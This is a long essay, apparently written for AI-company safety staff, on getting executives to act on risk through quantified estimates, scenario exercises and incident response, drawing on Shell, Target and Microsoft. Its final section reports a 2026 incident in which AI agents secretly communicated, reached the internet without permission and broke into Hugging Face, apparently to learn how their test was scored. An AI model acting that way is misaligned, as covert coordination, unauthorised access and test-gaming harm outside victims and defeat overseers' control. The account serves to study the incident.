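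Mistakes multiply in the same way. An expert who overestimates each of the three chances by a factor of just over two will overestimate the success rate by a factor of ten. In the example, the model really adds only $20 million a year if both success rates are ten times too high, and $2 billion a year if both are ten times too low. A chief executive could reasonably question whether such an uncertain estimate is useful.

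One answer is to work backwards from the decision. Suppose safeguards that cost $50 million a year would bring the success rate back down to 0.1%. With 100 attempts a year and $1 billion in losses per success, they pay for themselves if the model would otherwise raise the rate by more than 0.05 percentage points, to above 0.15%. The executives and the safety team then only have to agree on whether the rate would exceed that threshold, and they can order the tests most likely to settle it.

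The example also leaves out the possibility that better odds may tempt more groups to try. If 100 groups tried instead of 50, the expected loss with the model would be $600 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet capture this link between the success rate and the number of attackers.

### What the published models found

The most detailed results so far concern cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the estimated yearly loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. In some scenarios AI raised the estimate mainly by bringing in more attackers, while in others it mainly improved attackers' chances of success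 or increased the damage.

Very little of this came from human experts. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists. Nine agreed to take part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others, and then go through the estimates again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

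Both groups gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The tenfold error in the misuse example is therefore realistic.

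The estimates are especially doubtful for the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce risk, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the estimates for attacks without AI, which excluded some of the extreme losses that had raised the original average. Some of the apparent reduction in risk therefore comes from how the model playing the experts expressed uncertainty.

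Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and suggest using them to compare dangers and set priorities. The figures for "current" AI are also out of date, because they are based on a model that solved 55% of the problems in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The researchers made separate, much higher estimates for an AI that could solve every problem in their tests, and those are probably a better guide to a model like OpenAI's Astra.

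A small check of the method went better. Before sending a set of twelve baseline probabilities to an expert reviewer, the SaferAI researchers deliberately falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The check used only one reviewer, but it suggests that an expert in a well-documented field can at least spot a bad estimate.

Other researchers published different kinds of model in 2025, which Murray and colleagues describe in their methodology paper:

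- Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI use in cyberattacks. They looked for the most expensive steps in typical attacks and estimated how much AI reduces the cost of each.
- Luca Righetti, partly with John Halstead, worked out how much the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic would rise if a study found that AI gave students a particular amount of help. A company could read off the answer once it had the study's result.
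- Wisakanto and colleagues avoided exact probabilities. They sort likelihood and severity into broad bands that span orders of magnitude, which is a sensible precaution when experts can differ by a factor of ten.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concluded that established risk methods had so far been applied to frontier AI only to a limited extent.

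### Deciding in advance how much risk is too much

A company that can estimate a risk, even roughly, can also set a limit on it. Regulators in older industries set such limits. American aviation regulators allow a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

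*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold and contrasts it with the capability thresholds that AI companies use, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. In the misuse example, a company might refuse to release any model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar harm by more than one percentage point. The model raises it by about 16 points, so it fails. Even if both success rates were ten times too high, the model would add about two points and still fail. A company can therefore get a clear answer from a threshold even when its estimate is poor, as long as the risk is not close to the limit.

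Putting numbers on risk appeals to a safety team mainly because it makes executives commit early to a limit. Shortly before a launch, executives have a strong incentive to judge an estimate acceptable, and a limit they set months earlier makes this harder. Measuring risks in a common unit also helps them avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a worse one. The company could require a report to the board whenever an estimate exceeds the limit, which would give the safety lead direct access to the board at that point.

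Even so, Koessler and her co-authors consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for companies to base decisions directly on risk thresholds. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating what people will do with it.

OpenAI's current practice is fairly close to this advice. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But its risk tiers describe what a model can do. To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Probability estimates may influence that judgement, but outsiders can't tell how much.

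The figures OpenAI did publish about Astra, such as its 91.5% refusal rate, were test results, which are easy to mistake for estimates of risk. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 30 times would have a 93% chance of getting through at least once. The resulting harm would depend on how many people tried, what they learned and whom they attacked, none of which the refusal rate measures.

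### Events with no precedent

The best-known objection is that nobody has any basis for such probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a figure.

An estimate of risk can be based on past experience, theory or personal judgement. Car insurers use past experience when they look at the accident records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class, because nothing like it has happened. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan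 and Kapoor regard as guesswork, and forecasters' guesses about extinction differ enormously.

A good track record also does little to show that someone's estimates of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A safety lead could therefore have an excellent record on everyday predictions while habitually giving one-in-a-million dangers a 1% chance.

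This is a strong argument against treating an extinction estimate as a measurement. It is weaker against a model of billion-dollar cyberattacks, because criminals have carried out many attacks and analysts can check some of the model's steps against the record. Biological attacks have far fewer precedents. For loss of control, the comparison with a world without AI hardly makes sense, as Murray and colleagues concede. Safety teams often worry most about the dangers they are least able to quantify.

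Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their conclusion to public policy. Governments have to justify rules to the people who bear the costs, and a guess isn't a good enough reason. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers".

An executive who releases a model has accepted some chance of disaster, whether or not anyone has written it down. Suppose the safety lead thinks the chance is 2% and the chief executive thinks it is 0.01%. They could both call it "low" and leave the meeting believing they agree. If they write down an estimate for each step that would lead to disaster, they can find the step they disagree about and look for evidence on it. This is a good reason to use numbers in arguments inside the company, but it doesn't justify giving the board a single figure as if someone had measured it.

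### Weak data and convenient estimates

Data on even ordinary cyber risk is much poorer than a smooth loss curve might suggest. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that FAIR was the method banks used most to quantify cyber threats. It also quoted Rohan Amin, then JP Morgan's security chief, calling an estimate of the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". *SoK*, a 2021 review of cyber risk research by Woods and Böhme, found that researchers still disagreed about whether data breaches were becoming more frequent. It also showed that simple statistics can make security measures look harmful, probably because companies that face more attacks tend to buy more protection.

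SaferAI's researchers ran into the same difficulty when they built their nine scenarios. Attackers publish little and rarely mention their failures, victims hide breaches to protect their reputations, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic.

Advocates reply that heat maps rely on the same poor data and don't require anyone to show how uncertain it is. They add that a little data can narrow a range considerably, as in Hubbard's "rule of five". If an analyst picks five past incidents at random, there is a 93.75% chance that the median loss of all incidents lies between the smallest and largest losses among the five. The range misses the median only if all five losses fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%.

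The rule works for the median, but catastrophes are far from it. Suppose that in the misuse example 99 successes out of 100 cost $1 billion and the other one costs $1 trillion. The average cost of a success is then about $11 billion, so the expected loss is eleven times what a typical case would suggest. Five past cases chosen at random would have a 95% chance of including no trillion-dollar event. Murray and colleagues accept that experts find such extremes hard to judge intuitively, and they recommend modelling them separately.

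Uncertainty also gives executives room to get the answer they want. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. If an assessor in the three-step example lowered each step's chance of success from 14.4% to 12%, the overall success rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.17%, and each change would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different steps to different assessors, bringing in outsiders and having regulators check the results. A safety lead can also record the estimate and the reasons for each step before anyone has calculated which total would allow the release.

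## The case for scenarios and exercises

A chief executive can accept an estimate of a risk and still not know what to do if the harm occurs. Advocates of scenarios think leaders prepare only for events they can picture, and that a probability doesn't help them picture one. They want the safety lead to describe one specific way a harm could unfold, including the choices leaders would face, and then have the leaders practise making those choices. These advocates cite the history of an oil company more often than psychologists' experiments comparing stories with statistics.

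### Shell before the oil shock

From 1971 to 1981, Pierre Wack ran the Royal Dutch Shell planning group that studied the world outside the company. Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) openly describes how often the group failed to get a reaction.

By 1971 Shell's planners expected oil to become scarce and the producing countries to gain the upper hand. Their first scenarios described four futures: business as usual, a tripling of the tax that producing countries took, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear energy. Top managers could do nothing with them. Wack blamed the scenarios, which only listed unknowns, rather than a fear of uncertainty among the managers. The same managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, but for those decisions they had geology to reason with.

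For the next set of scenarios, in September 1972, the planners worked out what each of the main players wanted. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend. The planners concluded that a disruption was coming and expected it in 1975, when the producers would renegotiate an important price agreement. They also wrote scenarios in which the disruption never came, to show managers what that would require. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, depended on huge discoveries in every oil region at once, oil-producing countries willing to drain their reserves for money they couldn't use, and no war, accident or surge in demand.

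Top management took notice this time. It adopted scenario planning for the central offices and larger subsidiaries, and decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. The planners then presented the scenarios in long meetings to the next level of managers, who appreciated them. Over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

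In 1973 Shell's planners stopped offering managers a comfortable alternative. They said that the disruption would happen and that only its date and size were uncertain. They told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that their industry would soon grow slowly. Because many executives still wanted to build refineries and tankers, the planners added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the shock by 5 and 15 years, to work out how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

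According to Wack, Shell then gave its national companies more freedom to respond in their own ways and prepared for a much deeper recession than it would otherwise have expected. Shell (2013) puts the gains in the billions, from refineries it sold or chose not to replace. But Wack also wrote that the oil embargo of October 1973 convinced any managers who still had doubts, so the crisis must have caused some of the change.

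### How much of the story historians accept

Wack published this account twelve years after the embargo, when he was advising other companies on scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) found considerable hyperbole in the management literature that followed. After studying the scenario archive, Andersson concluded that Shell also used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) argues that the method gained its legitimacy from the "thought leadership" industry, and Fosbrook doubts that Wack's work affected Shell's strategy.

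Turnbull (2022) disagrees with that last point in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*. Wack's own papers show that his forecasts did influence the company, though Turnbull's account of how they did so is less flattering. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland set out to frustrate senior executives for four or five days at a monastery in Lurs, France, until the tension made them receptive.

Shell's foresight was real, but less unusual than the legend suggests. The historian Madureira credits Wack, Newland and the American diplomat James Akins with guessing what was coming. However, in 1967 a BP study had already foreseen a squeeze on supply, and other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages. If Shell did better than its rivals, it must be because of what its managers did with the warning, and that part of the story has the least independent evidence.

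*How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) reports that Shell's scenarios after 1973 had a far deeper impact because senior leaders had more ownership of them, even if the scenarios were perhaps less brilliant. Shell also had to train people and redesign its business planning. Most companies that write scenarios struggle to turn them into decisions, according to strategy+business. Jefferson, who once worked in Shell's planning group, also describes a mixed record of leaders heeding scenarios in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). A safety lead would therefore do well to write the scenario with someone from the chief executive's office, even if that means losing a few good ideas.

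### Writing half a page

A planner who follows Wack starts by separating what has already happened from what is still open. In Wack's example, once monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone can say that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares in about a week. For an AI company, what a model did in testing has already happened, while the number of criminals who will use it is still open. The planner then works out what each party wants and how it would act, and looks for the point where the reader would have to choose. A few scenarios are enough. Wack thought six were far too many, and he regretted not giving his scenarios proper names. Finally, the planner ties the story to something the reader is already worried about, which Shell's planners neglected to do in 1972.

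In the misuse example, a new model raises the yearly chance of at least one billion-dollar harm from about 10% to 26%. A safety lead could present the same risk to the board like this:

> Two hundred customers have been trying the new model for two weeks, and the general launch is on Tuesday. On Thursday morning, an analyst who reviews suspicious accounts finds five that seem to belong to one group, which may be students. Together they have asked for help with all three steps of the same plan. The model refused most of the requests and answered a few. By lunchtime the safety lead has compared the analyst's note with three test reports that different teams filed last month. Each describes modest help with one step. Nobody had multiplied the results, which together mean an attempt is three times as likely to succeed. Stronger safeguards would cost $50 million a year and take three weeks to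 install, and the analyst needs ten days to find out who the group is. The head of sales has promised Tuesday to the company's largest customer, and a rival will probably launch the week after. The chief executive can hold the launch with one phone call until the launch notice goes out at 5 p.m. on Friday. After that, any delay will be public. The chief executive is on a flight until three, and the safety lead has ten minutes at four. The choices are to launch on Tuesday, limit the model to its current customers, or wait three weeks.

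The scenario lets directors see that the evidence will still be ambiguous when time runs out, which they could not see from the 26% figure. They don't need to know how the group would carry out its plan. Some may also ask who decides if the flight is late, which the company can settle in advance with little effort.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

One writer will miss things that colleagues have noticed. In a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, the psychologist Gary Klein described a way to collect them, called the premortem. Before the team carries out a plan, the leader announces that it has failed disastrously, and everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons why. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, then look for ways to strengthen the plan. Before a release, the leader might say: "It is next June, and people have died because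 of something our model did. How did it happen?"

A premortem could help with the employee silence that Morrison and Milliken described. When the leader has asked everyone why the plan might fail, naming a problem counts as cooperating, and having nothing to say looks careless.

The experiment behind the premortem supports it less well than Klein suggested. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, and cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was past or future and whether it was certain or uncertain. Moving it into the past made little difference. When the event was certain, people gave longer explanations with more concrete incidents, but a longer explanation may still be wrong. In a 2010 study, Beth Veinott,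 Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That is useful just before a launch, but it doesn't show that people found the right problems.

### Making leaders play themselves

In a tabletop exercise, leaders act in their real jobs and respond to the scenario as it develops. A facilitator gives them an opening report, such as the half page above, and they decide what to do. The facilitator then adds new facts while a clock runs, some of which may follow from the leaders' own decisions. A journalist might call at half past three, or the analyst might link a sixth account to the group. Someone records who decided what and on what information. Afterwards the participants review the record and agree on changes, each with a person responsible and a date.

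Perhaps few boards do this for cyberattacks, but nobody has a good count. CSO Online's *Only 30 minutes per quarter on cyber risk* (2026) gives a figure of 41%, from a report by IANS, Artico Search and The CAP Group. The figure also covers incident escalation protocols and "other education and training", so it may include boards that have only sat through a course. According to IANS's announcement, the survey of directors had 17 respondents, and seven out of 17 is 41%. If the figure comes from those directors, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds.

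Lack of time is a large part of the difficulty. Three-quarters of the security chiefs surveyed said their board discussions typically last only 30 minutes, and these usually happen once a quarter, so a four-hour exercise would take as long as two years of briefings. One security chief, quoted anonymously by CSO Online, complained that directors were interested in the briefings but almost never followed up.

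There is little evidence that exercises change budgets, and mixed evidence that they change plans. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an exercise about a cyberattack on an AI system, as reported in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA drew on this exercise and a second one to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on sharing information about such incidents. Britain had a worse experience with Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu pandemic in 2016. The ministers and officials who took part learned that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. But much of the follow-up work was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

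### AI 2027 and other games

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. *AI 2027* follows a leading AI company month by month as it automates its own research and builds AI far more capable than people. In one of the story's two endings, humans go extinct.

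The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* to be read widely. According to the project's *About Us* page, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in an engaging style. The project also offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, a sensible precaution against readers treating one story as the only possible future. JD Vance, the American vice president, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, though it is much less clear whether it changed any of his decisions.

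The project has also developed a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people and has run it more than 30 times. The game starts at the point in the story, April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with the development of superintelligence, and all of them include cyberattacks. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The AI follows human intentions in only some of the games. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played, along with congressional staff and journalists, but the project names no executives among the players.

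In Intelligence Rising, a board game that academics have been developing since 2019, players take the roles of government leaders and company executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the game's main lesson, that runaway competition drives the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. That may well be true, but the designers wrote the rules under which the players compete, and those rules may have influenced the result.

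The research institute RAND has concentrated on governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players acted as the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran another exercise in its *Infinite Potential* series six times. Players first learned of a $200 billion Chinese programme to build human-level AI within a year, then heard that a leading American company believed it had built such AI and wanted government support. In both exercises, the players had to recommend a response to the president.

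None of these exercises is known to have put an AI company's chief executive or directors in their own roles. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part in CISA's exercise, but it isn't public whether they sent executives or security staff. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for safety drills, preferably at least once a year, partly to see how the company would hold up under business pressure. Such a drill would test the people who make release decisions, unlike a game between researchers and journalists.

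### The trouble with a convincing story

Suppose a disaster requires three steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of all three is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If a scenario's writer adds a fourth detail that is also 50% likely, the chance of the whole story falls to about 6%. Many readers will still find the longer version easier to believe, because each event seems to explain the next.

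People sometimes judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it, a mistake Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The typical estimate was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break, and its typical estimate was 0.47%. A break that follows an invasion is only one kind of break, so it can't be more likely than a break of any kind. If professional forecasters make this mistake, a board that has just read a gripping half-page scenario probably will too.

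Defenders of scenarios usually say that they test a company's readiness rather than forecast events. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's approach was never really about predicting the future. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) followed Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and found that the company's scenarios missed some major changes, which would be damning if they were meant as forecasts. But a fire drill that starts in the kitchen also prepares people for a fire in the basement. Likewise, leaders would have to decide whether to delay a launch on incomplete evidence in many different scenarios, so rehearsing one helps prepare them for others. A director could also fairly call every scenario unlikely even when a disaster is likely overall. If six independent routes to disaster each have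 a 12.5% chance, the chance of at least one is 55%.

This is a good defence of exercises, but it doesn't fit Wack's own account well. In 1972 the planners offered a range of possible futures, and at most a third of the decision centres acted. By Wack's telling, the planners did better in 1973, when they told managers outright that the disruption would happen. Executives may be most willing to act on a scenario once they treat it as a prediction. A safety lead who lets them do this will lose credibility when the details turn out wrong. Dutton and Ashford saw the same risk for anyone who pushes an issue.

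It is safer to keep the probability separate from the story. The 26% covers all the ways the harm could happen, and the story is only for finding out what the company would do. The safety lead can also apply the same arithmetic to the executives' own assumptions, as Shell's planners did with the three miracles. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding enough, so with three independent regions the chance that all would do so was under 3%. A successful launch also depends on several steps. The tests must have found every serious problem, the safeguards must hold, the monitoring must catch whoever gets past them, and someone must act on the alert in time. If each is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four go right is 66%.

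## The case for preparing to act when an incident happens

According to Wack, the 1973 oil embargo convinced the Shell managers his scenarios had failed to persuade. Citicorp created the first security chief's post only after Russian hackers had broken in. People who think such cases are typical doubt that a better briefing would have changed much. They think leaders rarely spend money to prevent a harm until they have experienced it, and then spend it quickly. A safety team should therefore use the months before an incident to work out what it will ask for when one happens.

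### Kingdon's windows

The best-known version of this idea is in the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon studied why the US federal government suddenly takes up some issues it has ignored for years. From 247 interviews about health and transport policy, he concluded that three things develop largely independently. People notice a problem, perhaps through a disaster or a new statistic. Specialists work out solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. Decision-makers become more or less willing to act with elections and changes in the public mood. Kingdon called the short period when all three coincide a policy window.

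A window for action can close because the disaster fades from the news, the officials who cared change jobs, or the government does something small and people consider the matter settled. It can also close because nobody has a workable proposal. The people who succeed have usually written theirs beforehand, tested it on colleagues and answered objections about cost. Kingdon also found that a crisis seldom puts an issue on the agenda by itself. It is more likely to do so if it confirms an existing suspicion or resembles other recent events.

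Leaders' attention is just as short-lived in a company, though a company has no elections and far fewer people to persuade. In the misuse example, the stronger safeguards cost $50 million a year and take three weeks to install. Suppose the chief executive turns them down in March, and in June a rival's model helps someone attempt an attack. A safety lead who already has the design, the price and an engineer to run the work could get approval that day. If the plan still takes six weeks to write, the chief executive may be busy with the next launch by the time it is ready.

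### What boards do after a breach

Other companies' breaches seem to alarm executives. In a survey of 735 IT and security staff published in 2015, the Ponemon Institute asked about the 2013 theft of customer data from Target. 13% said their senior managers had been extremely concerned about data breaches before the theft, compared with 55% afterwards. Budgets rose at 61% of the companies, by an average of 34%. A seller of security software sponsored the survey, and respondents had to remember what their managers used to think, so the true change may have been smaller.

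Suffering a breach does not reliably lead a company to spend more on security. In IBM's 2025 study of 600 breached organisations, 49% planned to invest more in security afterwards, down from 63% a year earlier. Leaders may see little reason to spend more, because many breaches cost shareholders almost nothing. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found that, in attacks on American public companies between 2005 and 2017, share prices fell by about 0.8% on average when attackers took customers' financial information and hardly moved otherwise. The companies that suffered the more damaging attacks did cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthen risk management.

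Companies also change their leadership after an incident. Rajiv Banker and Cecilia Feng (2019) found that a breach made a chief information officer 72% more likely to leave if a weakness in the company's systems had caused it. Breaches caused by fraud or human error had no such effect. Michel Benaroch and Anna Chernobai (2017) found that, among American financial companies that had IT failures, those whose share prices fell most added the most IT expertise to their boards. Some of what companies spend after an incident goes to repairing their image. Sung Choi and Eric Johnson (2019) found that American hospitals spent 64% more a year on advertising after a breach.

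Few studies follow boards long enough to show how long the changes last. Evidence from other settings suggests they fade. Justin Gallagher (2014) found that the number of American households with flood insurance rises by 9% in the year after a flood and returns to its old level within about nine years. Pamela Haunschild and colleagues (2015) found that drug companies concentrated on safety after a serious error, then drifted back towards other goals until the next one. After an incident, a safety lead should probably ask for changes that are hard to reverse, such as new equipment or a rule in the board committee's charter, before asking for extra staff, who are easier to cut in the next budget.

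### Target

Shortly before Christmas 2013, attackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards and personal information about as many as 70 million customers from Target. They got in with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Earlier that year, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detection system. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that the system had raised an alert before any data left the company, and that security staff in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Target analyst had asked for a closer review of the payment system before the attack.

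The chief information officer, Beth Jacob, resigned in March 2014. The chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, followed in May, although heavy losses at Target's new Canadian stores also counted against him. The advisory firm ISS recommended that shareholders vote against seven of the ten directors, but shareholders re-elected them all. Target then hired the security chief whose reporting line was debated by experts.

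Target's largest quick decision was to adopt chip cards, which are much harder to counterfeit than cards with only a magnetic stripe. By February 2014, within weeks of the breach, it had promised to spend $100 million on putting chips in its own cards and chip readers in its stores by early 2015. According to the Wall Street Journal, Target had tried chip cards about ten years earlier and dropped them, partly because executives, including Steinhafel, worried that they slowed checkout. Even so, the breach mainly brought the decision forward, because Target would have had to spend much of the money anyway. The card networks had already announced that from October 2015, retailers without chip readers would generally have to pay for counterfeit fraud.

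Chips were also only a partial answer, because they make stolen card numbers less useful to thieves but don't keep intruders out of a network or make anyone respond to an alert. Kingdon expected this kind of mismatch, because people with a favourite solution attach it to whatever problem comes up. A safety lead who has had a proposal ready for a year should check whether it would have prevented the incident before presenting it as the remedy.

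The breach cost Target about $292 million, of which insurers paid $90 million. In 2017 Target agreed to an $18.5 million settlement with 47 states and the District of Columbia. The settlement required Target to employ an executive to run a security programme and to let an independent assessor examine that programme. This made at least these two reforms harder to drop once the directors had lost interest.

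### Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email that 22 organisations kept on Microsoft's cloud service. Their targets included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated serious incidents for the US government, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The panel wanted Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors to publish a plan for reform, with dates.

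Microsoft had already started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. Two months later it discovered that Russian hackers had been reading its senior executives' email. In May 2024, a month after the panel's report, Microsoft expanded the initiative and announced that part of its top executives' pay would depend on meeting security goals. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees that whenever security conflicted with another priority, they should "do security". The board approved the details on 12 June, the day before Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to a congressional committee. From July 2024, security would determine one-third of the individual performance part of each top executive's annual bonus.

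The link to pay came only after the 2023 intrusion was followed by a second intrusion, a damning report and a hearing. This fits Kingdon's finding that crises work best in combination.

The link is also weaker than it sounds. Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. A third of the full bonus would have been about 4% of his pay, and the new rule puts less than that at risk because it applies only to the individual part of the bonus. In the rule's first full year, which ended in June 2025, Nadella received $96.5 million, including a cash bonus of about $9.6 million. The increase doesn't show that directors ignored security, since most of his pay depends on other things. But a chief executive who could fail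 completely on security and lose less than 4% of a year's pay has little financial reason to put it first.

Other parts of the programme may matter more. By September 2024, Microsoft said that it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security and that senior leaders reviewed progress every week. But in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, so the panel that had demanded the reforms could not check whether they lasted.

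### How people misread a near miss

An incident teaches leaders something only if they recognise it as a failure. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008. They asked students, NASA employees and space contractors to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions, such as skipping a review. Each participant read one of three outcomes: a success, a failure, or a near miss in which a serious problem arose and only luck saved the mission. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions, but participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

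In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible dust storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. They thought damage was just as likely as the other participants did, but the same probability felt less dangerous to them. This is a problem for advocates of quantified risk, because two directors can accept the same 26% and react differently if one of them has been through a few near misses.

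Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that the way a near miss is described can determine whether it makes people more or less cautious. People who heard only that a hurricane had left a house undamaged became less interested in insurance. Those who also heard that a falling tree had wrecked a neighbour's car became more cautious. A safety lead who reports that "the safeguards held" may therefore reassure the board unintentionally. A better report would state what would have happened if the one thing that went right had gone wrong, as long as that is true.

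### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had several near misses before its agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In training and testing that spring, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages on an internal system, and some reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

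| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The report describes no wider response |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a test in which agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken over the internal system | They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
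| 19 July | Another alert led them to the agents | They stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence matched a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July | They told Hugging Face, and OpenAI went public the next day |

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. A team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff knew about it eight days before those leaders took charge, but the information did not reach the people who decided to resume testing. The technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post that summarises it says "should have".

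It is less clear when the chief executive and the board learned of the problem. OpenAI reports that its teams briefed executives regularly once they understood the scale of the activity, but gives no date for the first briefing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly acknowledged a "significant security incident" on 21 July (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), so he knew by then, about eight weeks after staff first saw the warning signs. The board may have learned before or after that date.

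The outside investigation does not settle this either. It did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and some 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting choices.

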